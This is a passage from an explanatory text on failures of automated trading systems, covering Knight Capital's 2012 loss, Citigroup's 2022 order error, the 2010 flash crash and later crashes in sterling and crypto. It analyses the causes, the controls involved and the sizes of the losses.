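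At one minute per alarm, reviewing the day's alarms would take 168 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Each reviewer would find a real error about once every 100 minutes, and people who see that many false alarms tend to stop taking them seriously. At Knight Capital, automatic e-mails pointed to the fault before trading opened, but staff did not act on them.

Errors are easier to detect when they come in bursts, as they did in the headphone shop. The detector in the example normally raises about seven false alarms a minute. If a bad file made every action wrong, the detector could raise more than 100 alarms a second, and a simple count of alarms would reveal the problem at once. But this works only if the detector recognises that type of error. A catch rate of 99 percent is an average over many types, and in a burst of near-identical mistakes the detector is likely to catch almost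 all of them or almost none.

False alarms also matter less if nobody has to read them. Suppose the system declines any action the detector flags, declining a correct action costs $1, and a wrong action costs $1,000. The detector then costs about $10,000 a day in lost business and prevents $99,000 a day in losses, even though 99 percent of its alarms are false.

### What simple checks can catch

Many expensive errors, like the headphone shop's $5.10 price, are so large that a simple check would stop them. Protecting one more number conversion would have prevented the Ariane 5 failure.

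After the Lion Air crash, Boeing changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and is limited so that the pilots can override it by pulling on the control column. These changes don't require the software to work out which sensor has failed, which it usually couldn't do with only two.

Doing nothing is a good response only when the larger system can manage without the software for a while. The 737 MAX can fly without MCAS. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They cut power to the stabilizer motor and flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. Ariane 5, however, could not steer without guidance data, and the units that supplied the data could not restart in flight.

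A second check can remove most false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If two detectors like the one in the example must both flag an event before the system raises an alarm, about 98 true alarms and only 10 false ones remain each day. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 false alarms remain. The same applies to news. The CNBC and Reuters reports added almost no evidence for the tariff story because neither outlet had got it from Hassett, while a reporter standing outside the White House in 2013 could have settled the matter by looking at the building.

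A program that waited five minutes for that reporter after the tweet about the explosions would have avoided the episode, because the market had recovered by then. But if the tweet had been true, the same program would have sold after nearly everyone else, at a much lower price.

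## How did Knight Capital lose $460 million in 45 minutes?

On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital kept buying and selling shares for customers whose orders it had already filled. Staff took 45 minutes to stop it. Knight usually accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares.

The fullest account of that morning is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled the case against Knight by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of American stock markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings, so no court has tested them.

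### Old code on the eighth server

The program, an order router called SMARS, took in customers' orders (parent orders) and filled them by sending smaller child orders to exchanges and other trading venues. Knight had to update it because the New York Stock Exchange was starting a new scheme for small investors' orders on 1 August.

The router still contained the code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. When Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares traded for each customer's order and stopped the router from trading more once the order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program so that another application could use it, but nobody retested Power Peg. After the change, Power Peg would keep buying even after it had filled a customer's order for 500 shares.

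This did no harm for seven years because nothing activated the old code. Then, to activate the new code, Knight's programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. That would have been safe if Knight had removed Power Peg from every server. Knight installed the update in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required one to.

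When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg. Before Knight stopped the router, this old code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million executions, or completed trades, in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were filled but did not pass this on to the router. The SEC's press release (2013) gives 4 million as the number of orders sent, but the settlement gives that figure for executions and puts the orders only at "millions".

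Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It also had a short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares it didn't own and would have to buy them back. Its own trades had pushed many prices against it. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. The exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to The Trade, so Knight had to sell or buy back nearly all of the shares in the market.

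Knight built up the positions in 45 minutes, but part of the loss came afterwards. Popper (2012) reported in the *New York Times* the next day that Knight had lost $440 million, or about $10 million a minute, when it sold the stocks it had bought by accident. By October the firm had raised its figures to $457.6 million in trading losses and $461.1 million in total, according to WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results*.

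Knight survived only because a group of investors put in $400 million. In return they received stock convertible into 73 percent of the company, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012). Knight later paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under its Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to have controls on the orders they send to market.

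### The loss per second

Knight's loss fits the formula of rate times cost times exposure time. The firm made four million executions in 2,700 seconds, or about 1,480 a second. Each eventually cost about $115, so Knight lost an average of about $170,000 a second. The total loss was more than $2 million for each of the 212 customer orders.

The unwanted positions, long and short together, grew by about $2.5 million a second. They accumulated in an internal account called the 33 Account, which held trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on this account, but no software enforced it. The table shows estimates of what would have happened if the router had stopped automatically at that limit or at a looser one.

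| Limit on the unwanted positions | Time until the router stops | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $1 billion | 7 minutes | $69 million |
| No working limit | 45 minutes | $460 million |

These estimates assume that the positions grew at a constant rate and that Knight lost 7 percent of their value regardless of size. The 7 percent figure probably overstates the smaller losses, because smaller positions would have moved prices less. The growth rate was not in fact constant, because the fault later spread from one server to all eight. But if the servers shared the orders evenly, the starting rate was at least an eighth of the average, and the $2 million limit would still have stopped the router within seven seconds.

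The exact limit mattered little. A strict $2 million limit might sometimes have halted legitimate business, because the 33 Account held several kinds of positions. A $100 million limit would rarely have done so and would still have prevented about 98 percent of the loss.

### The missed chances

Knight had its first chance to catch the problem an hour and a half before the market opened. From 8:01 a.m., customer orders for early trading caused an internal system to e-mail a group of staff about the router. By 9:30 it had sent 97 e-mails, each describing the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them as they arrived.

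The SEC thought that Knight could have prevented the event by including the e-mails in its monitoring. That may be optimistic, because a reader would have had to recognise the name of a function the firm had not used for nine years and understand that "disabled" meant something was wrong. Still, Knight had 89 minutes to investigate, about twice as long as the faulty trading lasted.

Another chance came at the opening, when senior staff saw large positions building up in the 33 Account on a monitoring screen called PMON. PMON did not show the account's limit, so staff had to know it already, and it could not send automatic warnings or block orders. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures were wrong just when staff needed them. Because the 33 Account mixed positions from several sources, nobody could quickly tell where the large positions had come from.

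Knight detected the fault quickly and spent almost all of the 45 minutes diagnosing and stopping it. The firm had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading, losing about $10 million a minute.

One attempted repair, removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, made the problem worse. Customers' orders still carried the reused flag, which now activated Power Peg on those servers too. Reversing the latest release is standard advice in an outage, and it would have been harmless here if the orders had not changed. Disconnecting the router would have been safer because it did not require knowing the cause of the fault. It would have cost Knight some business, since the router handled about 1 percent of all trading in listed American shares, but far less than the $10 million a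 minute that the fault was costing.

Knight had also had a warning the previous October. After a weekend test of its disaster recovery plans, one trading desk kept using the test data to generate live price quotes on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight responded by restricting that system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to a checklist. These were sensible repairs to that system, but nobody asked whether another system might send bad orders for a different reason.

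Knight had other controls, but several of them checked orders before they reached the router, where the fault was. A price cap kept orders within 9.5 percent of the best price in the market, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening for the opening auction, as these 212 had. One trading group had automatic shutdowns that stopped some of its strategies from trading when losses passed a limit. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have revealed the problem at once.

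### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

Ten years later, a trader at Citigroup's London business made an error that was far larger on paper but cost about a tenth as much. Two British regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises their financial soundness. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) agree closely on the events.

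On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. A tool that could have helped build the basket of shares was unavailable, so the trader typed the details directly into the order system, but entered 58 million as the number of index units instead of the dollar amount. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

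The trader then checked a field that normally shows the basket's value. The field's price feed was down, and the software substituted a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58 million, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value, but the trader did not check them.

| What happened to the basket | Number of stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader enters it | 349 | $444 billion |
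| Hard limits block some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejects more, because of missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| A selling program receives the rest | 284 | $189 billion |
| Automatic checks suspend some during the selling | 242 | $163 billion |
| The others stay active until the trader cancels | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Total sold before the cancellation | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

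The hard limits, which traders could not override, blocked any order for a single stock above $2 billion or 200 million shares but did not limit the basket as a whole. The order system also listed 711 warnings in one box, with only the first 18 visible. The trader overrode all the softer ones with one click, without scrolling down. A second box then gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale, and the trader clicked "OK".

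The selling program split the orders into small pieces to sell over the day, so in nearly 14 minutes it sold less than 1 percent of their value. An index of European shares outside Britain still fell just over 4 percent from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA said the fall coincided with the sales but did not say how much of it they caused.

Citigroup's monitoring did not catch the error. The team that normally watched these trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While Citigroup was selling, that desk was phoning colleagues and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. Another team's software filtered out most of the warnings, and that team e-mailed about the problem 20 minutes after the selling ended.

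The trader found the mistake by luck at 9:07, while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The trader expected a long position of about $1.1 billion but saw a growing short position of $800 million. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the order, which stopped at 9:10:30. Detecting the error took about ten minutes, and diagnosing and stopping it took less than four. At Knight, diagnosing and stopping the error took longer than detecting it.

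Knight's loss was about 9.6 times Citigroup's $48 million loss. We can use the loss formula to separate the reasons for the difference, counting dollars of unwanted positions instead of individual actions.

| | Knight | Citigroup | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted positions added per second | $2.5 million | $1.7 million | 1.5 |
| Time until trading stopped | 45 minutes | 14 minutes | 3.3 |
| Loss per $100 of unwanted positions | $6.90 | $3.40 | 2.0 |

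The three ratios multiply to about 9.6. Knight lost more mainly because it took longer to stop. The difference in speed was the smallest of the three factors. The rates are averages over the whole event.

The fines were large compared with Citigroup's loss. The FCA imposed £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority £33,880,000, both after a 30 percent discount for settling. BaFin, the German regulator, fined the bank's German arm another €12,975,000 for inadequate trading controls (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). The news site Zawya linked that fine to the same mistaken orders and put the British fines at about $78 million in total.

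### Was speed to blame, or management?

Citigroup called the 2022 case "an individual error", according to Zawya. That is a fair description of the typing, but London also lacked the hard limit on the value of a whole basket that the bank's New York desk had had since 2013. By 2022 the New York limit stood at $4 billion, and the same limit in London would have cancelled every order. Citigroup added one there 11 days after the error.

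The Prudential Regulation Authority had been raising concerns about the bank's controls since 2018. In August 2020, internal auditors found that nobody was monitoring how traders overrode the softer warnings in this order system. In another audit that November, they judged only 61 percent of the trading desk's controls effective. Staff had also loosened a check that suspends selling in a stock once its price moves too far, raising the limit from 5 percent to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile. Nobody reviewed the setting again until after the error.

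Machine speed played a small part in the London case. The trader typed the order and clicked through the warnings by hand, and no program set the pace. The selling program was designed to sell slowly. The main problem was that one person could send $196 billion of orders onward with a click. Still, nobody could have sold shares in 283 stocks across Europe within 14 minutes without automation.

Speed made Knight's loss much larger. If the router had made only one trade a second, Knight would have lost about $310,000 in 45 minutes at the average loss per trade, and probably less, because such slow trading would hardly have moved prices. The SEC similarly wrote that speed can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

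But better management would have prevented the loss without slowing anything down. A second technician could have found the missed server, and the seven servers with the correct code handled the same kind of orders without trouble until staff removed that code. Because the loss is a product of speed and time, it can't sensibly be divided into a share from each. It is more useful to compare how easy each would have been to change. Slowing the router would have hurt the business every day, while a second check of each update would have taken a few minutes.

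The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* distinguishes two kinds of SEC findings. Some concerned limits on trading, such as the missing cap on Knight's total exposure. Others concerned general software practices, such as retesting old code and reviewing updates, and resembled a separate rule that the SEC had proposed but not yet adopted. Any firm that runs software can make the second kind of mistake. Missing limits are so expensive in a fast system because people cannot step in quickly enough to stop the losses themselves.

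An earlier fault at Citigroup was more like Knight's. In January 2021 the bank switched off some checks in its order router because another system already performed them. A bug also switched off the check for duplicate orders, and nobody noticed for four months. Then, in May, the router began sending about 600 orders a second for a single stock. Citigroup's monitoring raised no alert because it relied on the check that was off, and the exchange had to tell the bank about the problem. By the time staff cancelled the parent order, the router had generated 1,066,493 child orders. Slower trading would have reduced that number, but so would testing whether the remaining checks still worked.

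The regulators' accounts probably lean towards blaming management, because regulators had to show that each firm had broken a rule requiring adequate controls, and no rule forbade fast trading itself. Other firms may also have left old code on their servers or set their limits too high without losing anything, but regulators have little reason to publish detailed accounts of those cases.

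## How do many fast traders turn one large order into a crash?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed soon after one firm began to sell $4.1 billion of futures, and most had recovered within 40 minutes. Traders call this a flash crash, meaning that prices collapse and recover within minutes, largely because of how automated orders interact. People still disagree about the cause of this one. Knight and Citigroup could each trace their losses to a mistake, but the programs trading on 6 May seem to have worked as their owners intended.

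The order was larger than the fastest traders were willing to hold. They bought part of it, then tried to resell it, often to one another, and the price fell until slower buyers came in.

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote its main findings in *The Flash Crash* and add their own analysis of the trades.

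### A program that watched only volume

The firm was selling the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index. The holder of one contract gains $50 for every point the index rises and loses $50 for every point it falls. The index was at about 1,100, so each contract stood for about $55,000 of shares. A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis to protect itself against a fall while keeping the shares.

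According to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, the seller was Waddell & Reed, a Kansas mutual fund company that had made similar trades for decades. It wanted to sell 75,000 contracts to protect part of a $75 billion portfolio, on a day when Europe's debt crisis had already made investors nervous. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, it started a program that aimed to sell at 9 percent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

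The rule is meant to keep the seller a small part of the market, which usually limits the effect on the price. Heavy trading usually means that there are plenty of buyers, but volume includes every trade, and a contract can change hands many times without anyone wanting to keep it.

In the three days before 6 May, the market traded about 5,900 E-minis a minute, according to Kirilenko and colleagues' data. At that volume, the program would have sold about 530 a minute and taken 2 hours and 20 minutes to finish. On 6 May, trading was so heavy that the program finished in about 20 minutes.

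The program's own sales also added to the volume that set its pace. Suppose that other traders exchange V contracts a minute for their own reasons, and that each contract the program sells changes hands m times, including the first sale. If the program sells s contracts a minute, total volume is V + m × s. Setting s to 9 percent of that total gives

s = 0.09 × V / (1 − 0.09 × m)

If V is 20,000, the program settles at selling about 2,000 contracts a minute when m is 1, 3,300 when m is 5, and 18,000 when m is 10. If each contract changes hands more than 11 times, the program never settles and sells more every minute until it has nothing left to sell. The value of m that afternoon would be hard to determine, because E-mini contracts are identical and nobody can follow a single one from trader to trader.

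### Fourteen seconds of trading and a five-second pause

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often, at very low latency, and hold positions briefly, were among the first buyers. These firms earn a little on each trade and avoid holding much at once, so they soon wanted to sell what they had bought. Between 2:41 and 2:44, they, the fund and other traders sold enough to drive the E-mini down about 3 percent, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

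Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The regulators' staff called this a "hot potato" effect because the firms were passing the same positions among themselves. They traded about 1,900 contracts a second, compared with an average of about 100 a second for the entire market over the previous three days. A program that measured only volume would have treated this as a good time to sell.

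Hardly any buyers were left. Liquidity is how easily people can buy or sell something without moving its price much, and one measure of it is the number of orders waiting in the market. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts were waiting, less than 1 percent of that morning's level. At its average pace during the fall, the fund's program alone could have filled them in about 24 seconds.

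At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), the only place where the E-mini trades, stopped trading for five seconds. It does this when a chain of waiting orders would otherwise move the price by more than six index points, about half a percent. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange then reopened with an auction, as it does every morning, and set one price for all the orders that had collected.

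Prices steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise. The program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, more than half of the order, and it sold them while the market recovered. The size of the order therefore can't explain the fall by itself. The number of people ready to buy at the time also mattered.

In a statement on 1 October 2010, CME Group, which owns the exchange, credited the pause with giving people time to enter the orders that led to the recovery. That is plausible and fits the timing, but the company was praising its own safeguard. Prices had fallen so far that buyers might have returned a few seconds later even without the pause.

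### How the fall reached individual shares

The prices of the E-mini and the shares in the S&P 500 should move together, and arbitrageurs make money by closing gaps between them. When the E-mini fell, they bought it and sold either shares in the index or a fund that holds all of them. This added buyers to the futures market, but it also spread the fall to shares.

The worst share prices came after the E-mini had started to recover. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once a share falls to a certain price. Such an order usually sets no minimum sale price, so an investor who sets a stop at $36 may get $35.90 on a normal day and almost nothing if buyers have left the market. Some shares sold for a penny because the only offers to buy were stub quotes, token prices that market makers had posted without expecting anyone to accept them.

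At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 percent, from the previous day's close. The fall briefly wiped out about $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney (2010). Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08, the E-mini was nearly back to where it had started, and most shares had returned to reasonable prices.

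### Was a single order large enough to cause it?

CME Group objected to the emphasis on the fund's order. The order's 75,000 contracts were 1.3 percent of the 5.7 million traded that day. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the fund made less than 5 percent of sales, and it sold more than half its contracts while prices were rising.

These figures are compatible with the official account, but the 1.3 percent is misleading because it compares an order that took 20 minutes with a whole day's trading, much of which consisted of firms buying and selling the same contracts again. The number of contracts somebody had to hold at the end matters more. Kirilenko and colleagues compared investors who were mainly selling that day with investors who were mainly buying, and found that during the fall the first group sold 33,944 more contracts than the second group bought. The fund's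 program sold about 35,000 contracts in the same period, roughly equal to the whole difference.

The 5 percent figure partly reflects how the program worked. It aimed to trade 9 percent of the previous minute's volume, so whenever volume doubled from one minute to the next, its trades came to only 4.5 percent of current volume. A small share of rapidly growing volume can still be a large number of contracts.

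Another dispute is whether the program pushed prices down or waited for buyers. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund never placed orders that would trade immediately against existing buy orders. But the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, whose findings Kirilenko and colleagues summarise, reported that half of the fund's sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

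### Did the high-frequency traders panic?

The regulators' description of hot potato trading suggests that the fast firms behaved strangely under pressure. Kirilenko and colleagues, some of whom had worked for the CFTC, tested this with data on every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the buyer's and seller's accounts.

They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how each had traded. To find the firms that stand between buyers and sellers, they looked for accounts that traded at least 10 contracts on one of the three days before the crash, ended each day holding about as many contracts as they started with, and stayed close to that level throughout the day. They called the 16 most active of these accounts high-frequency traders and the other 190 or so market makers. Because the sorting used only the earlier days, an account's behavior in the crash could not affect which group it was in.

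They then compared, second by second, how each group's holdings changed as prices changed. If the high-frequency traders had panicked, this relationship should have changed during the 13 and a half minutes of the fall. Of more than 20 terms testing for a change in their trading, only one was statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. The relationship did change for the slower market makers.

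These firms were also unwilling to hold many contracts. Over all four days, the high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. Combined, those maximums were less than a fifth of investors' net sales during the fall. Traders who could sell shares against the futures they bought took most of the rest.

Even though high-frequency traders didn't change their behaviour, it could still do harm. They normally sell just before the price falls. On the three ordinary days, they made 55 percent of the sales that used up the last waiting buy orders at a price, compared with 34 percent of all sales to waiting buyers. When there are plenty of buyers, this only makes the price drop one step slightly sooner. On 6 May, it left fewer buyers for everyone else who was trying to sell. Shortly before the pause, these firms quickly sold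 about 2,000 contracts, and the price fell further.

The study's data cover only completed trades, so they can't show whether the firms cancelled their waiting buy orders. Such cancellations might help explain why so few buy orders were left. The regulators' staff had also drawn on an early version of the study, so it isn't fully independent support for the official account.

### Broken links between markets

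Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* offers a different explanation, based on the links between markets. As long as arbitrage works, somebody selling E-minis indirectly reaches everyone who wants to buy shares. If it breaks down, the seller can reach only the buyers in the E-mini market. Suppose those buyers can absorb 10,000 contracts at a fair price, and buyers elsewhere can absorb the equivalent of another 90,000. With arbitrage working, the seller could sell 75,000 contracts at a fair price. Without it, the seller would have to accept much lower prices for 65,000 of them.

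Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence for this suggestive. Their findings may seem to contradict the official account, in which arbitrageurs carried the fall from futures to shares. Kirilenko and colleagues also think arbitrageurs bought many of the contracts. Both accounts could be right if arbitrage linked the two markets in the early minutes and failed near the bottom. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, one of the two economists argues that people should watch cross-market arbitrage more closely for early signs of a crash, much as warning systems detect an earthquake's mild first waves.

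Signs of trouble may have appeared even earlier. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Easley, Lopez and O'Hara that found abnormally high "order-flow toxicity" in the hours before the crash. Order-flow toxicity measures the risk that market makers are trading with people who know more than they do. When it is high, they have a reason to withdraw.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with manipulating the E-mini market on that day and others. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they trade. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

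Spoofing works because trading programs treat waiting orders as information. They treat a large stack of sell orders as a sign that the price is about to fall, so they lower the prices they offer or stop buying. The spoofer's orders, like the false report of explosions at the White House, are false inputs that look just like real ones.

Sarao's plea establishes that he placed deceptive orders, but not that they caused the crash. He spoofed on many other days without a crash, and Waddell & Reed had made similar sales for decades without one. Each may have contributed on a day when the market was already weak. But Waddell & Reed's sales are easier to connect to the fall, because they left other traders holding contracts they didn't want, while Sarao's fake orders could only influence what others did.

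### A failure without a faulty program

CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". The evidence suggests that each program did roughly what its owner wanted. The fund's program sold at its set share of trading volume, the high-frequency traders kept their holdings small, and the arbitrageurs kept prices in line. The brokers' systems carried out their customers' stop-loss orders. CME Group said its safeguards had "operated as designed".

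If anything was a mistake, it was letting a program sell $4.1 billion of futures without regard to price. A minimum price would have stopped the selling as prices fell. But the fund was selling to protect itself against falling prices, so a minimum would have left it unprotected when it most wanted protection. A limit on contracts sold per minute would have avoided this problem but slowed the sale, which the firm wanted to finish before the market closed at 4 p.m. At 530 contracts a minute, the pace implied by the previous days' volume, the sale would have lasted until about 4:50.

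Knight could have found its fault by testing its own router, but testing each of the programs involved on 6 May by itself would probably have revealed nothing, because the trouble came from how they responded to one another. No participant could see the whole pattern. Other traders didn't know how large the fund's order was, and the fund's program couldn't distinguish a new buyer from a firm passing on a contract it had bought a second earlier. In Perrow's terms, the crash was much closer to a normal accident than Knight's loss was.

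### Two later crashes

Fast markets have had several similar episodes since. In two of them, falling prices forced people to sell, which lowered prices further.

| | American shares, 6 May 2010 | Sterling, 7 October 2016 | Bitcoin, 10–11 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fall | about 9% from the previous close (Dow Jones index) | almost 9% against the dollar | 14.5% from Friday's high |
| Duration | main fall of about 13 minutes | 38 seconds to the low | most forced sales within 40 minutes |
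| Recovery | nearly complete 23 minutes after the E-mini's low | to 2.2% below the starting price in about 12 minutes | partial |
| Broadly agreed | heavy selling met too few buyers | heavy selling at a quiet hour, which hedging probably made worse | forced sales of positions built on borrowed money |
| Still unsettled | how much each group of traders contributed | what started the selling | the main cause |

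### Sterling, 7 October 2016

*The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (BIS, 2017) describes how sterling began to fall just after midnight in London, when few people trade it. The Bank of England supplied much of the analysis for the BIS (Bank for International Settlements), an institution owned by central banks. On one of the main trading platforms, sterling fell from $1.2600 to $1.2494 in eight seconds, while traders exchanged about £252 million, almost all of it through people selling sterling.

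The market was still coping, and the gap between buying and selling prices had hardly changed. At 00:07:15 the price reached $1.24 and the gap suddenly widened. Nineteen seconds later, waiting orders to buy sterling had run out on several platforms, and at 00:07:41 somebody sold at $1.1491.

Much of the selling pressure probably came from banks that had sold currency options. Suppose a bank has sold a customer the right to sell it £100 million at a fixed price. The bank will lose money if sterling falls, so it protects itself by selling some sterling in advance, perhaps £30 million. If sterling then falls, the customer becomes more likely to use the option, so the bank may have to raise its total sales to £50 million, selling another £20 million while the price is falling. Some banks leave this to software that sells regardless of how many buyers there are.

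Using data from 12 of the most active dealers, the BIS group estimated that hedging and customers' orders, including stop-loss orders, could have required up to £3.5 billion of sales between the highest and lowest prices, or about £400 million for each percent of the fall. Trading on the two platforms it studied totalled just over £2 billion in the ten minutes around the crash. Dealers probably didn't make all £3.5 billion of those sales, because some could use their own judgment and the market was barely working. The estimated pressure to sell levelled off near the lowest prices, which may help explain why the fall ended there.

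The effect of forced selling depends on how far it moves the price. If each fall of 1 percent forces sales that lower the price by another g percent, those sales force further sales, and so on. Adding up all the rounds gives

total fall = first fall / (1 − g)

Suppose £400 million of forced sales lowers the price by 0.5 percent in the afternoon, when London and New York are both trading. Then g is 0.5, and an initial fall of 1 percent grows to 2 percent. If the same sales lower the price by 0.9 percent at midnight, g is 0.9 and the fall grows to 10 percent. Once g reaches 1, the formula no longer applies, and the price keeps falling until the forced sellers finish or new buyers arrive. The BIS group also thought the market would probably have coped better during busier hours.

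Nobody has established what started the selling. The *Financial Times* article that early commentators blamed, about the French president's demands over Brexit, appeared ten seconds after the fall began and contained nothing new. The group couldn't rule out a typing error or deliberate manipulation, but found little or no hard evidence of either.

The automatic pauses may have worked less well than in 2010, when the pause stopped all E-mini trading because the contract traded in only one place. The CME stopped trading in sterling futures for ten seconds at 00:07:15 and later for two minutes, but sterling itself kept trading elsewhere. Some automated market makers use futures prices to set their own prices and trade futures to offset their risk, so the halts probably made it harder for them to keep buying. The BIS group couldn't separate the effect of the halts from the effect of the steep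 fall just before the first one.

People were slow to return as well. Some firms stopped trading for two to 30 minutes, and many of their programs couldn't restart until a manager approved it. The staff on duty in Asia often had lower risk limits and less experience with sterling. Even so, no major financial institution suffered a material loss, and the crash hardly affected other markets.

### Crypto, 10–11 October 2025

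On Friday 10 October 2025, President Donald Trump announced a 100 percent tariff on Chinese imports, and cryptocurrency prices fell steeply. Bitcoin dropped from a high of about $122,600 that day to about $104,800, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*. Smaller currencies fell much further, and one called ATOM briefly went from $4 to a tenth of a cent on Binance, a large crypto exchange.

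Many traders had used borrowed money. A trader who puts in $10,000 and borrows $90,000 can hold $100,000 of bitcoin, but a 10 percent fall wipes out everything she put in. To protect the loan, the exchange automatically sells her bitcoin before that happens, perhaps after a 9 percent fall. This sale, called liquidation, pushes the price down a little, which may trigger the next borrower's liquidation. The 14.5 percent fall was enough to wipe out anyone who had bought bitcoin worth about seven times their own money at Friday's high, unless they added more money.

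The forced sales came in a burst. Amberdata's *How $3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds* counted $6.93 billion of liquidations in the 40 minutes after 20:50 UTC and $9.89 billion by 03:00. CoinShares put the total at $19 billion, perhaps because it counted more exchanges. SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds*, from a law firm, gives a similar total of $19.3 billion across at least 1.6 million accounts, but calls it value destroyed. That probably overstates the losses, because liquidation totals usually measure the size of the positions closed. The trader in the example would add $91,000 to the total after a 9 percent fall but lose at most $10,000.

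These accounts come from companies that sell crypto data, investments or advice, so they are weaker evidence than the official studies of 2010 and 2016. They agree that liquidations made the fall worse. SKrypto adds that the main cause is still disputed, and lists possible causes including a deliberate attack, too much borrowing, and a lack of rules for market makers.

The exchanges' rules also spread the losses. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* describes accounts in which all of a trader's holdings jointly back her loans. This lets gains on one holding cover losses on another in calm markets, but in the crash it meant that a collapse in one small currency could force the sale of everything else in the account. Some traders couldn't add money or close positions themselves because the exchanges' screens had frozen.

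Exchanges also used automatic deleveraging. If an exchange can't sell a failed trader's position for enough to cover the debt, it closes the profitable positions of traders who had bet the other way. A careful trader might have owned one currency and bet against another, so that she would lose little if both fell. The exchange could close her profitable bet and leave her with the currency that was still falling.

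## What is speed worth, and when does a pause pay for itself?

The benefits of fast trading are harder to notice than a crash because they come as fractions of a cent on millions of ordinary trades. The main benefit is a narrower spread, the gap between the price an investor pays for a share and the price she can sell it for. If she can buy at $20.02 and sell at $20.00, the two-cent spread goes to the market maker, who stands ready to trade at both prices.

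Part of the spread covers the market maker's risk of trading at an outdated price. If he offers to sell at $20.02, he has to honour the offer until he withdraws it. If good news then makes the share worth $20.10, the first buyer to react takes his shares, and the market maker loses eight cents on each. Traders call this being picked off. A faster market maker can withdraw his offers in time, so he can charge a narrower spread, but faster buyers increase the risk. Speed could therefore make trading either cheaper or more expensive.

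### Evidence that automation made trading cheaper

Trading became cheaper while fast trading spread, but Jones (2013) points out in *What do we know about high-frequency trading?* that this does not prove that one caused the other. A change at the New York Stock Exchange in 2003 allowed a better test. Until then, floor clerks typed in most changes to the best prices by hand and could barely keep up. On 29 January, the exchange began to replace them with software that published each new price immediately. It started with six stocks, added more than 200 over the next two months, and moved the rest to the new system on 27 May.

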